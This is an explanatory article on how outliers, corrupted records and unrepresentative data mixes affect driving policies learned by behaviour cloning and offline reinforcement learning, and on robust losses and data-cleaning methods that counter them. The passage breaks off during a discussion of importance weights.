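# How outliers and atypical training data change learned policies, and how training data is cleaned to prevent it

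## What is an outlier in the training data of a policy?

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat follows a simple policy that an engineer wrote by hand. Nobody can write out the full rule for driving a car or treating a patient, so engineers have a machine learn it from recordings of people doing the task, or from logs of what an earlier system did and what happened as a result. This learned policy depends heavily on those records. Some of them misreport what happened, some show a person doing the task badly, and a few show emergencies that most drivers or doctors seldom meet. Statisticians have studied unusual observations for some 250 years, according to *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020), and for most of that time they looked for ways to reject them or limit their effect. Doing the same with a policy's training data is risky,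 because an unusual record may be the only one that shows what to do when a child runs into the road.

### A car that learns to brake

Suppose a company wants a car to learn when to brake. It fits a few hundred cars with a camera, a radar and a logger, which records the car's speed, the gap to whatever is ahead and how hard the driver is braking ten times a second. Each recorded drive is a demonstration, a recording of an expert (usually a person) doing the task the policy should learn. The policy takes the speed and the gap as input and outputs a braking force. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write a policy as π(a|s), the probability of each action a in the situation s. They add a version that depends on observations alone, for systems whose sensors pick up only part of the situation, such as a car whose radar can miss a dog that the driver saw.

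The simplest way to get a policy from the drives is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train the policy to give the action that the demonstrator took in each situation. The policy predicts a braking force for a recorded moment, and training adjusts it to reduce the difference from what the driver did. Training measures only how closely the policy matches the driver, not whether the car would crash, so the method assumes that an expert produced the data, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

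Offline reinforcement learning adds a score, called a reward, so each record now has four parts: the situation, the action, the situation that followed, and the reward. The reward might be a large penalty for a collision and a small one for a jolt. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, using only a fixed set of past experience. Both Levine and colleagues and the more recent *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) give driving as an example where live trials are too dangerous. Without trials, nobody can test a guess, so if no driver in the data ever braked gently ten metres behind a stopped lorry, the algorithm has to estimate what would have followed.

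### Four causes of an unusual record

*Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974), a guide for experimenters at a US Army laboratory, defines an outlier as an observation that appears to deviate markedly from the rest of its sample. Here, too, an outlier is a record far from most of the data by some stated measure, whatever the cause. Outliers in the braking data have at least four possible causes, and each calls for different treatment.

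An erroneous record misreports what happened. For example, wet leaves on the radar cover can produce a reading of a two-metre gap on a clear road, or one car may log its speed in miles per hour in a file that otherwise uses kilometres per hour. Engineers should correct such records where they can (multiplying by 1.6 repairs the speed) and delete them where they cannot. Grubbs says that an experimenter who believes a gross departure from procedure produced a value should discard it, whether or not it agrees with the other values, unless a reliable correction exists. Agreement with other values does not show that a value is correct. A speed of 30 miles per hour, read as 30 kilometres per hour, looks like ordinary town driving, so the error is not an outlier.

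A poor demonstration is an accurate record of a bad action. For example, a driver looks at a phone, notices a stopped lorry late and has to brake with full force. For behaviour cloning, the bad action should be removed, or an expert should replace it with the right one, because the policy will otherwise copy it. Offline reinforcement learning can use the bad action if the reward marks it as bad, since the record shows the consequences of braking late. Even for cloning, deleting the whole drive would waste useful data, because the emergency stop may be the right response to a gap of ten metres, although the two seconds of inattention before it are bad driving.

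A rare genuine case is a correct record of a situation that seldom occurs, such as a child running out from between parked cars and the driver stopping in time. It should stay in the training data. Grubbs likewise advises analysts to keep extreme values that come from natural variation and process them like any others. The argument is stronger for a policy than for an average, because the data may contain no other example from which the policy could learn that response. Treating such a record like any other may not be enough, however, when it is one in a million.

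Someone may also plant records in the data, such as drives in which the driver never brakes for vehicles with a certain sticker. Engineers should remove these records and distrust everything else from the same source. Planted records may be hard to find, because people who tamper with data often adapt to make their records look normal (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009, *Anomaly Detection*).

It is easy to say how to treat an outlier once its cause is known, but the cause is usually unknown. Foorthuis reviewed the existing ways of classifying anomalies and chose not to base his own on causes, because analysts usually cannot determine them from the data. Suppose the radar gap drops from 40 metres to 5 for half a second and then returns to 40. A metal joint in a bridge could have produced a false echo, or a motorcyclist could have cut across the lane, and the logged numbers would be identical.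 Camera footage or a workshop report on the radar might show which happened, but a statistical test uses only the logged numbers. Patient records pose the same problem, since a sick patient and a loose electrode can both produce an alarming trace. Chandola and colleagues list the patient's own abnormal condition alongside instrument and recording errors as sources of anomalies.

### Odd alone, odd in context, odd as a sequence

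Records also differ in how they deviate, which affects how easy they are to spot. The easiest to spot is a single extreme value, such as the height of 246 centimetres that Foorthuis uses as an example. In the braking data, it might be a deceleration of 40 metres per second squared, which is several times what road tyres can deliver and would mean that either the sensor failed or the car hit something.

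Other values are odd only in their context. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a temperature of 35 °F, which is normal for a certain place in winter but an anomaly there in summer. *MSAD* (2025), a study of anomaly detection in time series, stresses that such values lie inside the usual range of the data. A check on the range alone will therefore pass them. Hard braking on an empty road is another example. The data contains plenty of hard braking behind vehicles that stopped suddenly, and plenty of empty road, but hardly ever the two together. The driver's foot may have slipped, or the driver may have braked for a dog that the radar missed. In the second case, the action was right and the record of the situation is incomplete. Which actions look odd also depends on what the engineers count as context, which they have to choose beforehand. If they choose speed and gap but leave out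 pedestrians on the kerb, a good deal of sensible braking will look like an anomaly.

Finally, a sequence can be anomalous as a whole. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) describes stretches in which each moment often looks normal and only the combination is anomalous. A speed reading of 50 kilometres per hour is normal, and so is moderate braking, but forty seconds of moderate braking at exactly 50 means that the speed sensor has stuck. A run of short, light brake applications, none of them unusual, is harder to interpret, because it could come from a loose contact in the pedal sensor or from an experienced driver pumping the brakes of an old car on ice. Behaviour cloning that treats every tenth of a second as a separate example cannot distinguish these two causes, because they differ only in the pattern over time.

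### When the whole training set is unusual

So far, most of the data has been ordinary driving, and an outlier was whatever lay far from it. But if the company uploads only the seconds around hard braking to save storage, nearly every record will be an emergency. A training set is atypical when its mix of situations differs strongly from the deployment distribution, which is how often each situation occurs where the policy is used. This one is atypical even if every record in it is correct and every driver is skilled.

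Whether a braking event is an outlier depends on the other events in the dataset. In a set of 1,000 braking events, 950 might be gentle, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, and 50 might be emergency stops at 8. (Real values would scatter around these two, which would change the figures but not the point.) The mean is 1.35 and the standard deviation is about 1.5. The emergency stops lie 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a simple test that flags everything beyond three will flag all 50. If the mix is reversed, with 950 emergency stops and 50 gentle events, the mean rises to 7.65 and the standard deviation stays the same. The emergency stops are then only 0.2 standard deviations from the mean, while the gentle events are 4.4 away, so the same test would remove every example of gentle braking from the training set.

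With equal numbers of each, every event lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the test flags nothing. It also flags nothing when the set contains only emergency stops.

This problem follows from the definition of an anomaly. Foorthuis defines an anomaly as a departure from the rest of the data, so if emergencies make up most of the data, they cannot be anomalies. Chandola and colleagues state that methods that work without labels assume normal cases are far more frequent than anomalies, and that these methods raise many false alarms when the assumption is wrong. To find out that a training set is atypical, someone has to compare it with an outside figure, such as the number of hard stops an average car makes in 10,000 kilometres.

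### Why a wrong action costs a policy more than a classifier

A policy's mistake can change its next input, unlike a mistake by a program that labels photographs. If a policy driving a car brakes half a second late, the next gap its radar measures will be shorter than if it had braked on time. That gap may be shorter than any in the demonstrations, in which case the policy has no example to follow and is more likely to err again.

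*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how a policy's errors compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in situations like those the expert met, and a drive consists of T decisions. If errors did not affect later decisions, the expected number of errors would be Tε. But a first error can come at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the policy also errs at every step after it, adding up to T further errors. The expected total can therefore reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 decisions, the photograph labeller averages 0.1 errors, while the policy may average as many as 10.

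Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach this upper bound, but many stay below it. If an expert could undo a mistake within a few steps, and the training data covers the situations that the policy itself brings about, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Their algorithm, DAgger, builds up such data by letting the current policy act, asking the expert what the right action would have been in each situation that came up, adding the answers to the data and training again. The analysis also explains why a low error rate on recorded drives proves little, since in a recording the next situation follows from what the human did. Only a closed-loop test, in which the policy's own actions determine what it meets next, can reveal compounding errors.

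The standard illustration is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image, plus laser range finder data in the early version, and output a steering direction. The first version learned from 1,200 simulated road images, and Pomerleau already warned in *ALVINN* that training on real driving would have to include examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake. Human drivers stay near the centre, so their recordings never include the view from the edge of the road or the steering that leads away from it.

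Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), used software to create the missing records. It shifted each camera image sideways in 25-centimetre steps, seven to the left and seven to the right, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to match. After about five minutes of watching a person drive, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017) says that the van drifted to the roadside and could not recover, and it doesn't mention the shifted images, though Pomerleau listed the drift as a potential problem.

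Their own experiments support the general point, though. They trained a robot to make a bed from 50 demonstrations. With plain behaviour cloning, the demonstrations rarely included a failed attempt, so the robot learned little about when to try again. Adding small random disturbances to the demonstrator's controls forced the person to make corrections, which would count as flaws if demonstrations were judged by smoothness. When objects were lying on the bed, the robot covered 97 per cent of it after training with the disturbances and 63 per cent after training without them.

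With ALVINN, it was also difficult to tell bad records from valuable ones. On a long straight road, the network received hundreds of similar images, a temporarily atypical training set that could make it forget how to take bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 images and, for every 15 new ones, discarded the 10 on which the network already did best. This rule kept images of bends, but it also kept images from moments when the driver had briefly steered the wrong way, because the network did badly on both. The driver's mistakes would eventually have filled the store, so Pomerleau chose the other five discards at random. This prevented any image, whether of a mistake or a bend, from staying in the store indefinitely.

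## How can a few extreme examples change a policy, and can training resist them?

Pomerleau threw away some stored images at random to keep drivers' mistakes from filling the store. Most later methods keep the data and change how strongly each record affects training. Suppose 100 records in the braking data have the same speed and gap. In 98 of them the driver braked at 1 metre per second squared, and in the other two at 9. A faulty pedal sensor may have produced the two hard stops, or two drivers may have seen a child whom the radar missed. The policy receives only the speed and gap, so it has to treat all 100 situations alike.

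### From the mean to the median

A loss function turns the difference between the policy's action and the driver's into a penalty, and training minimizes the total penalty. The loss is usually squared error, whose slope grows in proportion to distance, so a record 8 units away pulls on the policy's action eight times as hard as a record 1 unit away. The pulls balance at the mean, which is 1.16 here. Each of the 98 gentle records pulls the action down with a strength of 0.16, and each of the two hard stops pulls it up with a strength of 7.84, for a total of 15.68 in each direction.

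Under absolute error, every record pulls on the prediction equally hard, however far away it is, and the pulls balance at the median, which is 1. If 30 of the 100 drivers brake hard, the median is still 1, but the mean rises to 3.4, an action that none of them took and that is needlessly hard for a clear road and far too weak to save a child. With 50 hard stops, every value between 1 and 9 gives the same total penalty, and with 51 the median jumps to 9. In a training set made up mostly of emergencies, the gentle records therefore lose their influence.

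Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad record is enough to do this to the mean. If 99 records show a gentle deceleration of 1 and a sensor fault logs one of 900, the mean is 9.99, and a larger error would raise it further. The median of those 100 records would stay at 1 even if 49 of them were bad, however large the bad values were, but 50 bad records could push it arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is one half. No sensible estimator can do better, because once most of the records are bad, there is no way to tell from the values alone which group is the bad one.

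The breakdown point is only a rough guide for policies. A car's braking has a physical maximum, so bad data cannot push it arbitrarily far, but a car that always brakes at 3.4 is already useless. The median protects only against extreme actions, not faulty inputs. If a gap of 40 metres is logged as 4,000, that single record can tilt the whole fitted relation between gap and braking, even when the fit minimizes absolute error.

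A policy can also output a probability for each action instead of a single answer. After training on the 100 records, it would brake hard with a probability of 2 per cent. If it draws a new action at each of its ten decisions a second, it will brake hard about once every five seconds in this situation. If it always takes the most likely action, it will brake gently every time, and the two hard stops will have no effect. Many robot policies output a normal distribution of fixed width. *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) shows that training such a policy amounts to minimising squared error, so the answer is again 1.16.

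### Huber loss and trimmed loss

When the data is clean and ordinary braking scatters around its centre in a bell curve, the mean of a few records usually lies closer to the centre than their median does. The Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, is a compromise between the mean and the median. For a difference x and a threshold δ, the penalty is x²/(2δ) if |x| is at most δ, and |x| − δ/2 if it is larger. A record's influence on the answer grows with distance up to the threshold and then stays constant. With a threshold of 1, two hard stops move the answer from 1 to 1.02.

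Trimmed loss removes the worst-fitting records altogether. The procedure fits the policy, drops a fixed number of records with the highest loss, fits again on the rest, and repeats until it drops the same records each time. Shen and Sanghavi (2019) studied this approach in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*. If the procedure drops 5 of the 100 records, it removes both hard stops and the answer is exactly 1. With 30 hard stops, 25 would remain, so engineers need to know roughly how many records are bad before they start. The table gives the braking, in metres per second squared, that each loss produces.

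| Loss | 2 hard stops | 30 hard stops | 51 hard stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.16 | 3.40 | 5.08 |
| Absolute error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 8.04 |
| Trimmed squared error, 5 records dropped | 1.00 | 3.11 | 5.29 |

If the two drivers did see a child, none of these losses gives the right answer, because the policy has no input that shows the child. If the engineers add the camera image, the two records differ from the other 98, and a network trained with squared error can learn from them. A loss that caps or drops badly fitting records may prevent this. Early in training, the network cannot yet recognise the child, so the two hard stops have the largest errors and may lose their influence before the network learns what sets them apart.

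### Median-of-means behaviour cloning

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) presents a cloning method based on an estimator called median-of-means, which splits the data into random batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. With ten batches of ten records, the two hard stops can change the averages of at most two batches. At least eight batches still average 1, so the median is 1.

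For a policy, the method works with losses instead of actions, and it trains a second, rival policy alongside the main one. Each training step has four parts:

1. Shuffle the data and split it into batches.
2. For every batch, compute the average loss of the main policy minus that of the rival.
3. Pick the batch with the median difference.
4. Use that batch to change the main policy so that the difference falls, and the rival so that it rises.

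Each policy improves its side of the comparison by moving closer to the expert, so both should end up near the expert's policy.

The theory assumes that an expert produced more than half of the records and that the rest, a fraction ε, may contain anything. It also assumes a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. A batch may hold at most 1/(3ε) records, which guarantees that at least two thirds of the batches are clean, so choosing the batch size requires an upper bound on ε beforehand. If 20 per cent of the data is bad, the limit is 1.67, which leaves one record per batch. If more than a third is bad, the limit falls below one record and the condition cannot hold, although the theorem allows any ε below half.

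Under these assumptions, the expected squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's is at most of the order of log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, N is the number of records, δ sets the small probability that the guarantee fails, and τ is the value of the objective at the end of training. The first term shrinks with more data, as it does for ordinary cloning from a flawless expert. But τ includes a term proportional to ε, which more data does not remove. The bound on the loss of total reward is 1/(1−γ)² times the square root of this sum, where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, the multiplier is 10,000. Robust training does not reduce this multiplier, which reflects the same quadratic growth that Ross and colleagues derived for compounding errors.

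Liu, Tang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, with 60,000 records for each. They replaced up to 20 per cent of the expert's actions, either with the extreme values −1 and +1 or with random values in between. On the corrupted data, ordinary cloning failed badly, but their method scored almost as well as ordinary cloning did on clean data. With 15 per cent corruption, ordinary cloning still did badly when the data was increased from 5,000 to 80,000 records. The robust method took 134 to 597 seconds to reach 95 per cent of the expert's performance, 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as cloning on clean data, which took 49 to 174 seconds.

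They also compared it with a method that repeatedly reweights each record by how likely the previous policy was to take the recorded action. They object that reweighting wrongly reduces the weight of genuine, informative records that have a high loss. That criticism is fair, but it probably applies to their own method too. A batch that contains a rare emergency stop tends to have an unusual loss, and the median leaves out unusual batches whatever the cause.

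Another defence changes the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network. A standard optimiser uses a small batch of records to compute a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network, and mixes it into a running average of earlier gradients. Ilboudo, Kobayashi and Sugimoto (2021), in *Adaptive t-Momentum-based Optimization for Unknown Ratio of Outliers in Amateur Data*, give a gradient less weight the further it lies from that average. The weight is (ν + d)/(ν + D), where d is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the squared distance from the average, scaled by the gradients' usual variation. A small ν sharply reduces the weight of distant gradients, and a very large one gives every gradient nearly the same weight. The method estimates ν during training, so nobody has to know the share of bad demonstrations beforehand, although it assumes that this share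 is below half.

### How one bad record spreads through value estimates

In behaviour cloning, a bad action mostly affects what the policy does in similar situations. Offline reinforcement learning can spread the damage much further, because it estimates the total reward that will follow each action. The estimate for a record is r + γV(s′), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the value of the next situation s′.

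Suppose a logging fault enters a reward of 1,000 for one moment at a junction, all other rewards are close to zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If no other record covers that moment, the situation one step earlier gets a value of about 990. At ten decisions a second, the situation ten seconds before the junction still gets about 366, so any driving that leads there appears very good. If 99 correct records cover the same moment, averaging reduces these values to about 10 and 4. An error therefore spreads furthest from situations with few records, and genuine rare cases also have few records.

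An error in the recorded next situation can do the same, even when the rewards are correct. If the radar fails for an instant and the log shows an empty road straight after late braking, the algorithm credits late braking with the high value of an empty road.

In implicit Q-learning (IQL), a widely used offline algorithm, these errors reach the policy through weighted cloning. Each record receives the weight exp(A/λ), where A, the advantage, is how much better the action seems than the average action in that situation, and λ controls how strongly the advantage affects the weight. Suppose a false reward gives the two hard stops a weight of 100, while the other 98 records keep a weight of 1. The weighted mean, and so the policy's braking, is then 6.37. If the hard stops instead get low value estimates and a weight of 0.1, the mean is 1.02. Hu proves a general upper limit on how far poor actions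 can shift the policy. This limit grows with their share of the data, their weight and their distance from the good actions. With equal weights, the limit in the example is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16, which equals the actual shift from 1 to 1.16.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, measured how much damage such errors do. They took recorded experience of three simulated robots from D4RL, a public benchmark, and corrupted 30 per cent of the records. In separate tests, they added noise of one standard deviation to the situation, the action, the reward or the next situation. They then scored the learned policies in an undisturbed simulator, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. IQL averaged 43.6, about 31 per cent below its score on clean data. The scores of EDAC and MSG, which estimate values with groups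 of networks, fell by more than 60 per cent.

Wrong next situations hurt IQL most, and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, they reduced its score to 1.3. Yang and colleagues found that such errors make the value targets heavy-tailed, meaning that a few targets lie extremely far from the rest, which is where squared error does worst. Noise in the rewards had no such effect. Their algorithm, Robust IQL, makes three changes:

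- It puts all observations on a common scale.
- It learns the values with the Huber loss.
- It trains several value networks and uses one of their lower estimates, which reduces the value of records on which the networks disagree.

Robust IQL averaged 60.0 overall, and 51.5 on Hopper when the next situations in the data were wrong. Under noise chosen to do as much harm as possible, it averaged 56.2, compared with 33.1 for IQL. The Huber loss helped most when several elements were wrong at once.

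Disagreement between networks can help identify corrupted records, but networks also tend to disagree about situations they have rarely seen, so the penalty probably reduces the influence of rare genuine cases too. The tests could not show this because all their unusual records were artificial noise.

Plain behaviour cloning lost only 0.4 per cent, but this is weak evidence that it is robust. Cloning never uses rewards or next situations, so two of the four kinds of corruption could not affect it, and its average score was only 23.7. Random noise added to actions also largely averages out under squared error. When Yang and colleagues instead chose harmful noise for the actions, cloning's score on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, fell from 35.8 to 14.0. Ordinary cloning may have failed so badly in Liu, Tang and colleagues' tests because they replaced actions with values centred on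 zero. If 20 per cent of the actions are replaced this way, a policy trained with squared error learns actions a fifth weaker than the expert's.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the harm to IQL fades as the dataset grows, provided that total corruption grows more slowly than the number of records. This condition fails if a constant 30 per cent of records is wrong, so the proof does not apply to a company that keeps collecting data with the same faulty sensors.

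### Later tests of Robust IQL

Robust IQL has done less well in later tests, particularly with little data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, again corrupted 30 per cent of the records, but used more tasks and cut some datasets to 10 or 1 per cent of their size. Robust IQL scored lower on average than plain IQL in three of the four settings.

| Corruption | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|
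| Random noise in situations | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Random noise in situations, actions and rewards | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| Worst-case noise in situations | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Worst-case noise in situations, actions and rewards | 33.6 | 27.5 |

The first difference is negligible, but the large advantage of 2023 is gone.

An algorithm can also avoid the chain of value estimates, as Decision Transformer does by predicting the next action from previous situations and actions and the total reward still to come. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that it withstood corruption much better than value-based methods when only a tenth of the data was kept. Their version, Robust Decision Transformer, improved on it by 29 per cent overall. It weights each record by exp(−βe²), where e is the prediction error and β is a setting,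 and it replaces actions whose errors are far larger than usual with the policy's own predictions.

The braking example shows how the replacement step can go wrong. If the policy predicts 1 for all 100 records, the two hard stops each have an error of 8 and the others have none. Each hard stop's error is then 7 standard deviations above the mean error. Xu and colleagues recommend a threshold of about 5, so the procedure would permanently overwrite both hard stops with gentle braking. This works well if the pedal sensor was broken, but if the driver was braking for a child on the road, it replaces a correct demonstration with a false one.

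Deleting corrupted records did not fully restore performance in the *ADG* tests either, especially with little data. Deletion leaves gaps in the recorded sequences, which sequence models cannot handle. Liu, Yang and colleagues therefore used diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise, to detect suspicious records and then repair them from the moments before and after. With random noise in the situations, repair raised IQL's score from 24.9 to 37.4 and Decision Transformer's from 45.0 to 58.3.

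Hu tested losses that cap a record's influence, or reduce it towards zero as the record gets further from the prediction, in the step that turns values into a policy. On HalfCheetah data drawn half from an expert policy and half from a mediocre one, changing squared error to absolute error lowered the score from 62.6 to 59.1. Showing the learner high-advantage records more often raised the score to 92.6 with squared error and 93.3 with absolute error. These are the best scores reached during training, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. In this test, the choice of records mattered far more than the choice of loss. Sampling by advantage also ranks records by their consequences instead of their rarity, so an emergency stop that prevented a collision could keep its influence, as long as the reward and value estimates are correct.

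A simulator score may also not reflect all of the damage. *Robust IQL* policies still spread their probability over extreme actions after training on corrupted data, according to *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025). This barely affects the score if the policy always takes its most likely action during the test. But when the policy keeps learning from live trials, it wastes many of them on extreme actions.

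No method has performed best in every test so far. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) reports experiments that replaced 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the original actions with uniformly random ones. The paper's own method performed best at every level on a cube task. On a maze task, an older method, ReBRAC, did better than the paper's method at 20 and 30 per cent but worse at 40 per cent.

### Small groups with opposing signals

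A few unusual examples can also disturb training. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) looked for the examples whose losses changed most from one training step to the next. They found pairs of small groups that shared a prominent feature but pulled the network in opposite directions. For instance, a large area of sky appears in many pictures of aeroplanes, but also in pictures of other things.

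In driving, the shared feature might be bright brake lights. Most drivers who see them brake, but in a few records the lights belong to a queue in the next lane and the driver carries on. If x is the strength of the brake-light signal inside the network and w is its weight, the output is wx. The two groups pull w in opposite directions, and it settles where the pulls cancel. Under squared error, a training step of size η multiplies w's deviation from that balance point by 1 − ηx². With η = 0.1 and x = 1, the factor is 0.9, so the deviation shrinks. If training amplifies the signal to x = 5, the factor becomes −1.5, so each step carries w past the balance point to 1.5 times its previous distance, and the loss is high for one group and then for the other. Rosenfeld and Risteski observed similar swings in real networks, which grew until the overall loss spiked.

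Most of this work used image classifiers, so it is an inference that driving policies behave the same way. If they do, a few drives past a queue could disrupt what the policy has learned about brake lights in general. Deleting those drives would make training smoother, but the remaining data would not train the policy to distinguish which lane the lights are in, so it would brake for all of them.

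The swings occur where the loss curves sharply, so that a small change to the network raises the loss a lot. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) hypothesises that corrupted data creates these sharp regions, and tests an optimiser designed to find flatter ones. The optimiser improved both IQL and Robust IQL on D4RL, under random and worst-case corruption. This method doesn't require identifying the bad records, which is an advantage when nobody knows which ones they are, but its effect on rare genuine cases remains an open question.

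### Two opposite meanings of robustness

Most of the methods above reduce the influence of records that the policy fits badly. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) increases their influence, though researchers also call this robustness. DRO prepares for a change in the mix of situations after training by minimising the loss for the worst mix within set limits. One version, conditional value at risk, minimises the average loss over the worst-fitting records, which make up a chosen share of the data.

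In the braking example with squared error, the worst-fitting 10 per cent consists of the two hard stops and eight gentle records, and the best answer for those ten is 2.6. With absolute error it is 1. For the worst 2 per cent, squared error gives 5, halfway between the two groups. If the hard stops are sensor faults, DRO makes the car brake much too hard on an ordinary road. If they are emergencies and the camera shows the child, DRO makes the network focus on the records that a trimmed loss would discard. We would expect a high loss in both cases, so the loss can't be used to choose between the methods.

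Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tried to combine the two aims. They had found that DRO performed poorly and erratically on large real datasets, and identified outliers as one cause. Their method drops a small fraction ε of the records with the highest loss, then applies DRO to the rest. In their experiments, it gave better and steadier results than DRO alone, but they tested it on classification tasks, not policies.

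The method works if faulty records fit even worse than rare genuine ones. This is plausible for a wrongly labelled photograph in a group that the classifier has partly learned, but much less plausible for an emergency stop that appears twice in the data. In the braking example, dropping one record leaves one hard stop, and the best answer for the ten worst-fitting records is then 1.8. Dropping two removes both hard stops and gives 1, so the policy learns nothing from the emergencies if one more record is dropped. The engineers have to choose how many records to drop without knowing how many are faulty. They could exempt a hard stop from being dropped if camera footage confirmed that a child was there, but someone would have to check the footage.

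## What happens when most of the training data comes from emergencies?

Even if engineers have confirmed from camera footage that every emergency stop in their data is genuine, the data can mislead a policy if emergencies are far more common in it than on the road. This imbalance occurs when a company uploads only the seconds around hard braking, or when engineers add emergencies so that the policy has enough examples to learn from.

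### How the mix changes the meaning of a warning

Suppose emergencies make up 1 in 1,000 moments on the road but half of the training data. The policy's only sign of an emergency is a shadow moving between parked cars, which the camera picks up in 40 per cent of emergencies and 2 per cent of ordinary moments. The shadow is therefore 20 times as likely in an emergency as in an ordinary moment.

A million moments on the road include 1,000 emergencies and 999,000 ordinary moments. A shadow appears in 400 of the emergencies and 19,980 of the ordinary moments, so when there is a shadow, the probability of an emergency is 400/20,380, or about 2 per cent. A training set with 1,000 moments of each kind contains 400 emergencies with a shadow but only 20 ordinary moments with one, so the policy learns a probability of 400/420, or about 95 per cent.

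If drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared in an emergency and at 1 otherwise, a policy trained with squared error learns the average braking in each row of the table.

| | Probability of an emergency, road | Probability of an emergency, training data | Average braking, road | Average braking, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 2.0% | 95.2% | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| No shadow | 0.06% | 38.0% | 1.0 | 3.7 |

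The second row would do more damage because most driving involves no shadow, so the car would brake at 3.7 nearly all the time. Deleting bad records would not help, because the data contains none.

The correction is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Seeing the shadow multiplies the odds of an emergency by 20, whatever they were before. They were 1 to 1 in the training data and are 1 to 999 on the road, so the learned odds need this adjustment:

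odds on the road = learned odds × (odds of an emergency on the road ÷ odds of an emergency in the training data)

Here that gives 20 × 1/999, and odds of 20 to 999 are a probability of 20/1,019, as before.

The engineers need to know how often emergencies occur on the road, and each kind of moment has to look the same in the training data as it does there. The second condition can easily fail. Suppose the loggers save ordinary moments only when the driver brakes hard, and 10 per cent of those moments contain a shadow. In the data, a shadow is then only 4 times as likely in an emergency as in an ordinary moment, and the corrected probability is 0.4 per cent, a fifth of the true value.

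### A hidden choice of costs

Many policies take the action that is more likely to be right instead of averaging. Suppose a missed emergency causes harm M and a false alarm causes harm F. If p is the real probability of an emergency, braking is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when the odds of an emergency, p/(1 − p), exceed F/M. A policy trained on the half-and-half data brakes when the learned odds exceed 1, which happens when the real odds exceed 1/999. That is the best rule if a missed emergency is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm.

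Nobody chose that figure, and it may or may not be a good one. Braking for every shadow catches 400 emergencies per million moments and causes 19,980 false alarms, about 50 for each emergency caught. This is the right decision if a miss is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm. On a quiet street, where a false alarm causes a jolt and a miss could kill a child, even 999 is probably too low. On a busy motorway, a needless full stop can itself cause a crash, so the right ratio may be well below 50.

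Training on the natural mix also involves an implicit choice about how to weigh mistakes, because a policy that learns the real probabilities and takes the likelier action treats needless braking and failing to brake as equally bad. It would never brake for a shadow, because the probability of needing to is 2 per cent, which is less than half. Including a larger share of emergencies than occurs naturally may therefore produce a better policy.

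Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a theorem for choosing the proportions of a two-class training set to suit given costs. For a cost ratio of 50, the braking data would need about 20 ordinary moments for every emergency. But Elkan also argued that changing the balance has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. It seems safer to correct the odds first and then choose a braking threshold from the costs, because anyone can inspect the threshold and change it without retraining the policy.

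### When the mix does little harm

The mix matters less when the evidence is strong. Suppose the camera clearly shows a child in the road, and this is a million times more likely in an emergency. The learned odds of an emergency are then a million to one and the real odds are about 1,000 to one, so the policy should brake in either case. With these proportions, the more likely action changes only if the evidence is between 1 and 999 times more likely in an emergency. Weak cues such as the shadow fall in that range.

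The model also has to be capable of representing both kinds of driving. A straight line that relates braking to the gap cannot fit both gentle braking in traffic and full braking in front of a child, so the mix of ordinary and emergency data determines where it makes errors. A large neural network can fit both, so adding emergencies doesn't necessarily make its ordinary driving worse.

### Importance weights in deep networks

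Engineers often try to correct the mix during training with importance weights. An example's importance weight is its probability when the policy is in use divided by its probability in the training data. In the half-and-half set, each ordinary moment gets a weight of 0.999/0.5, or 1.998, and each emergency gets 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. After weighting, ordinary moments and emergencies count in the same proportions as they occur on the road.

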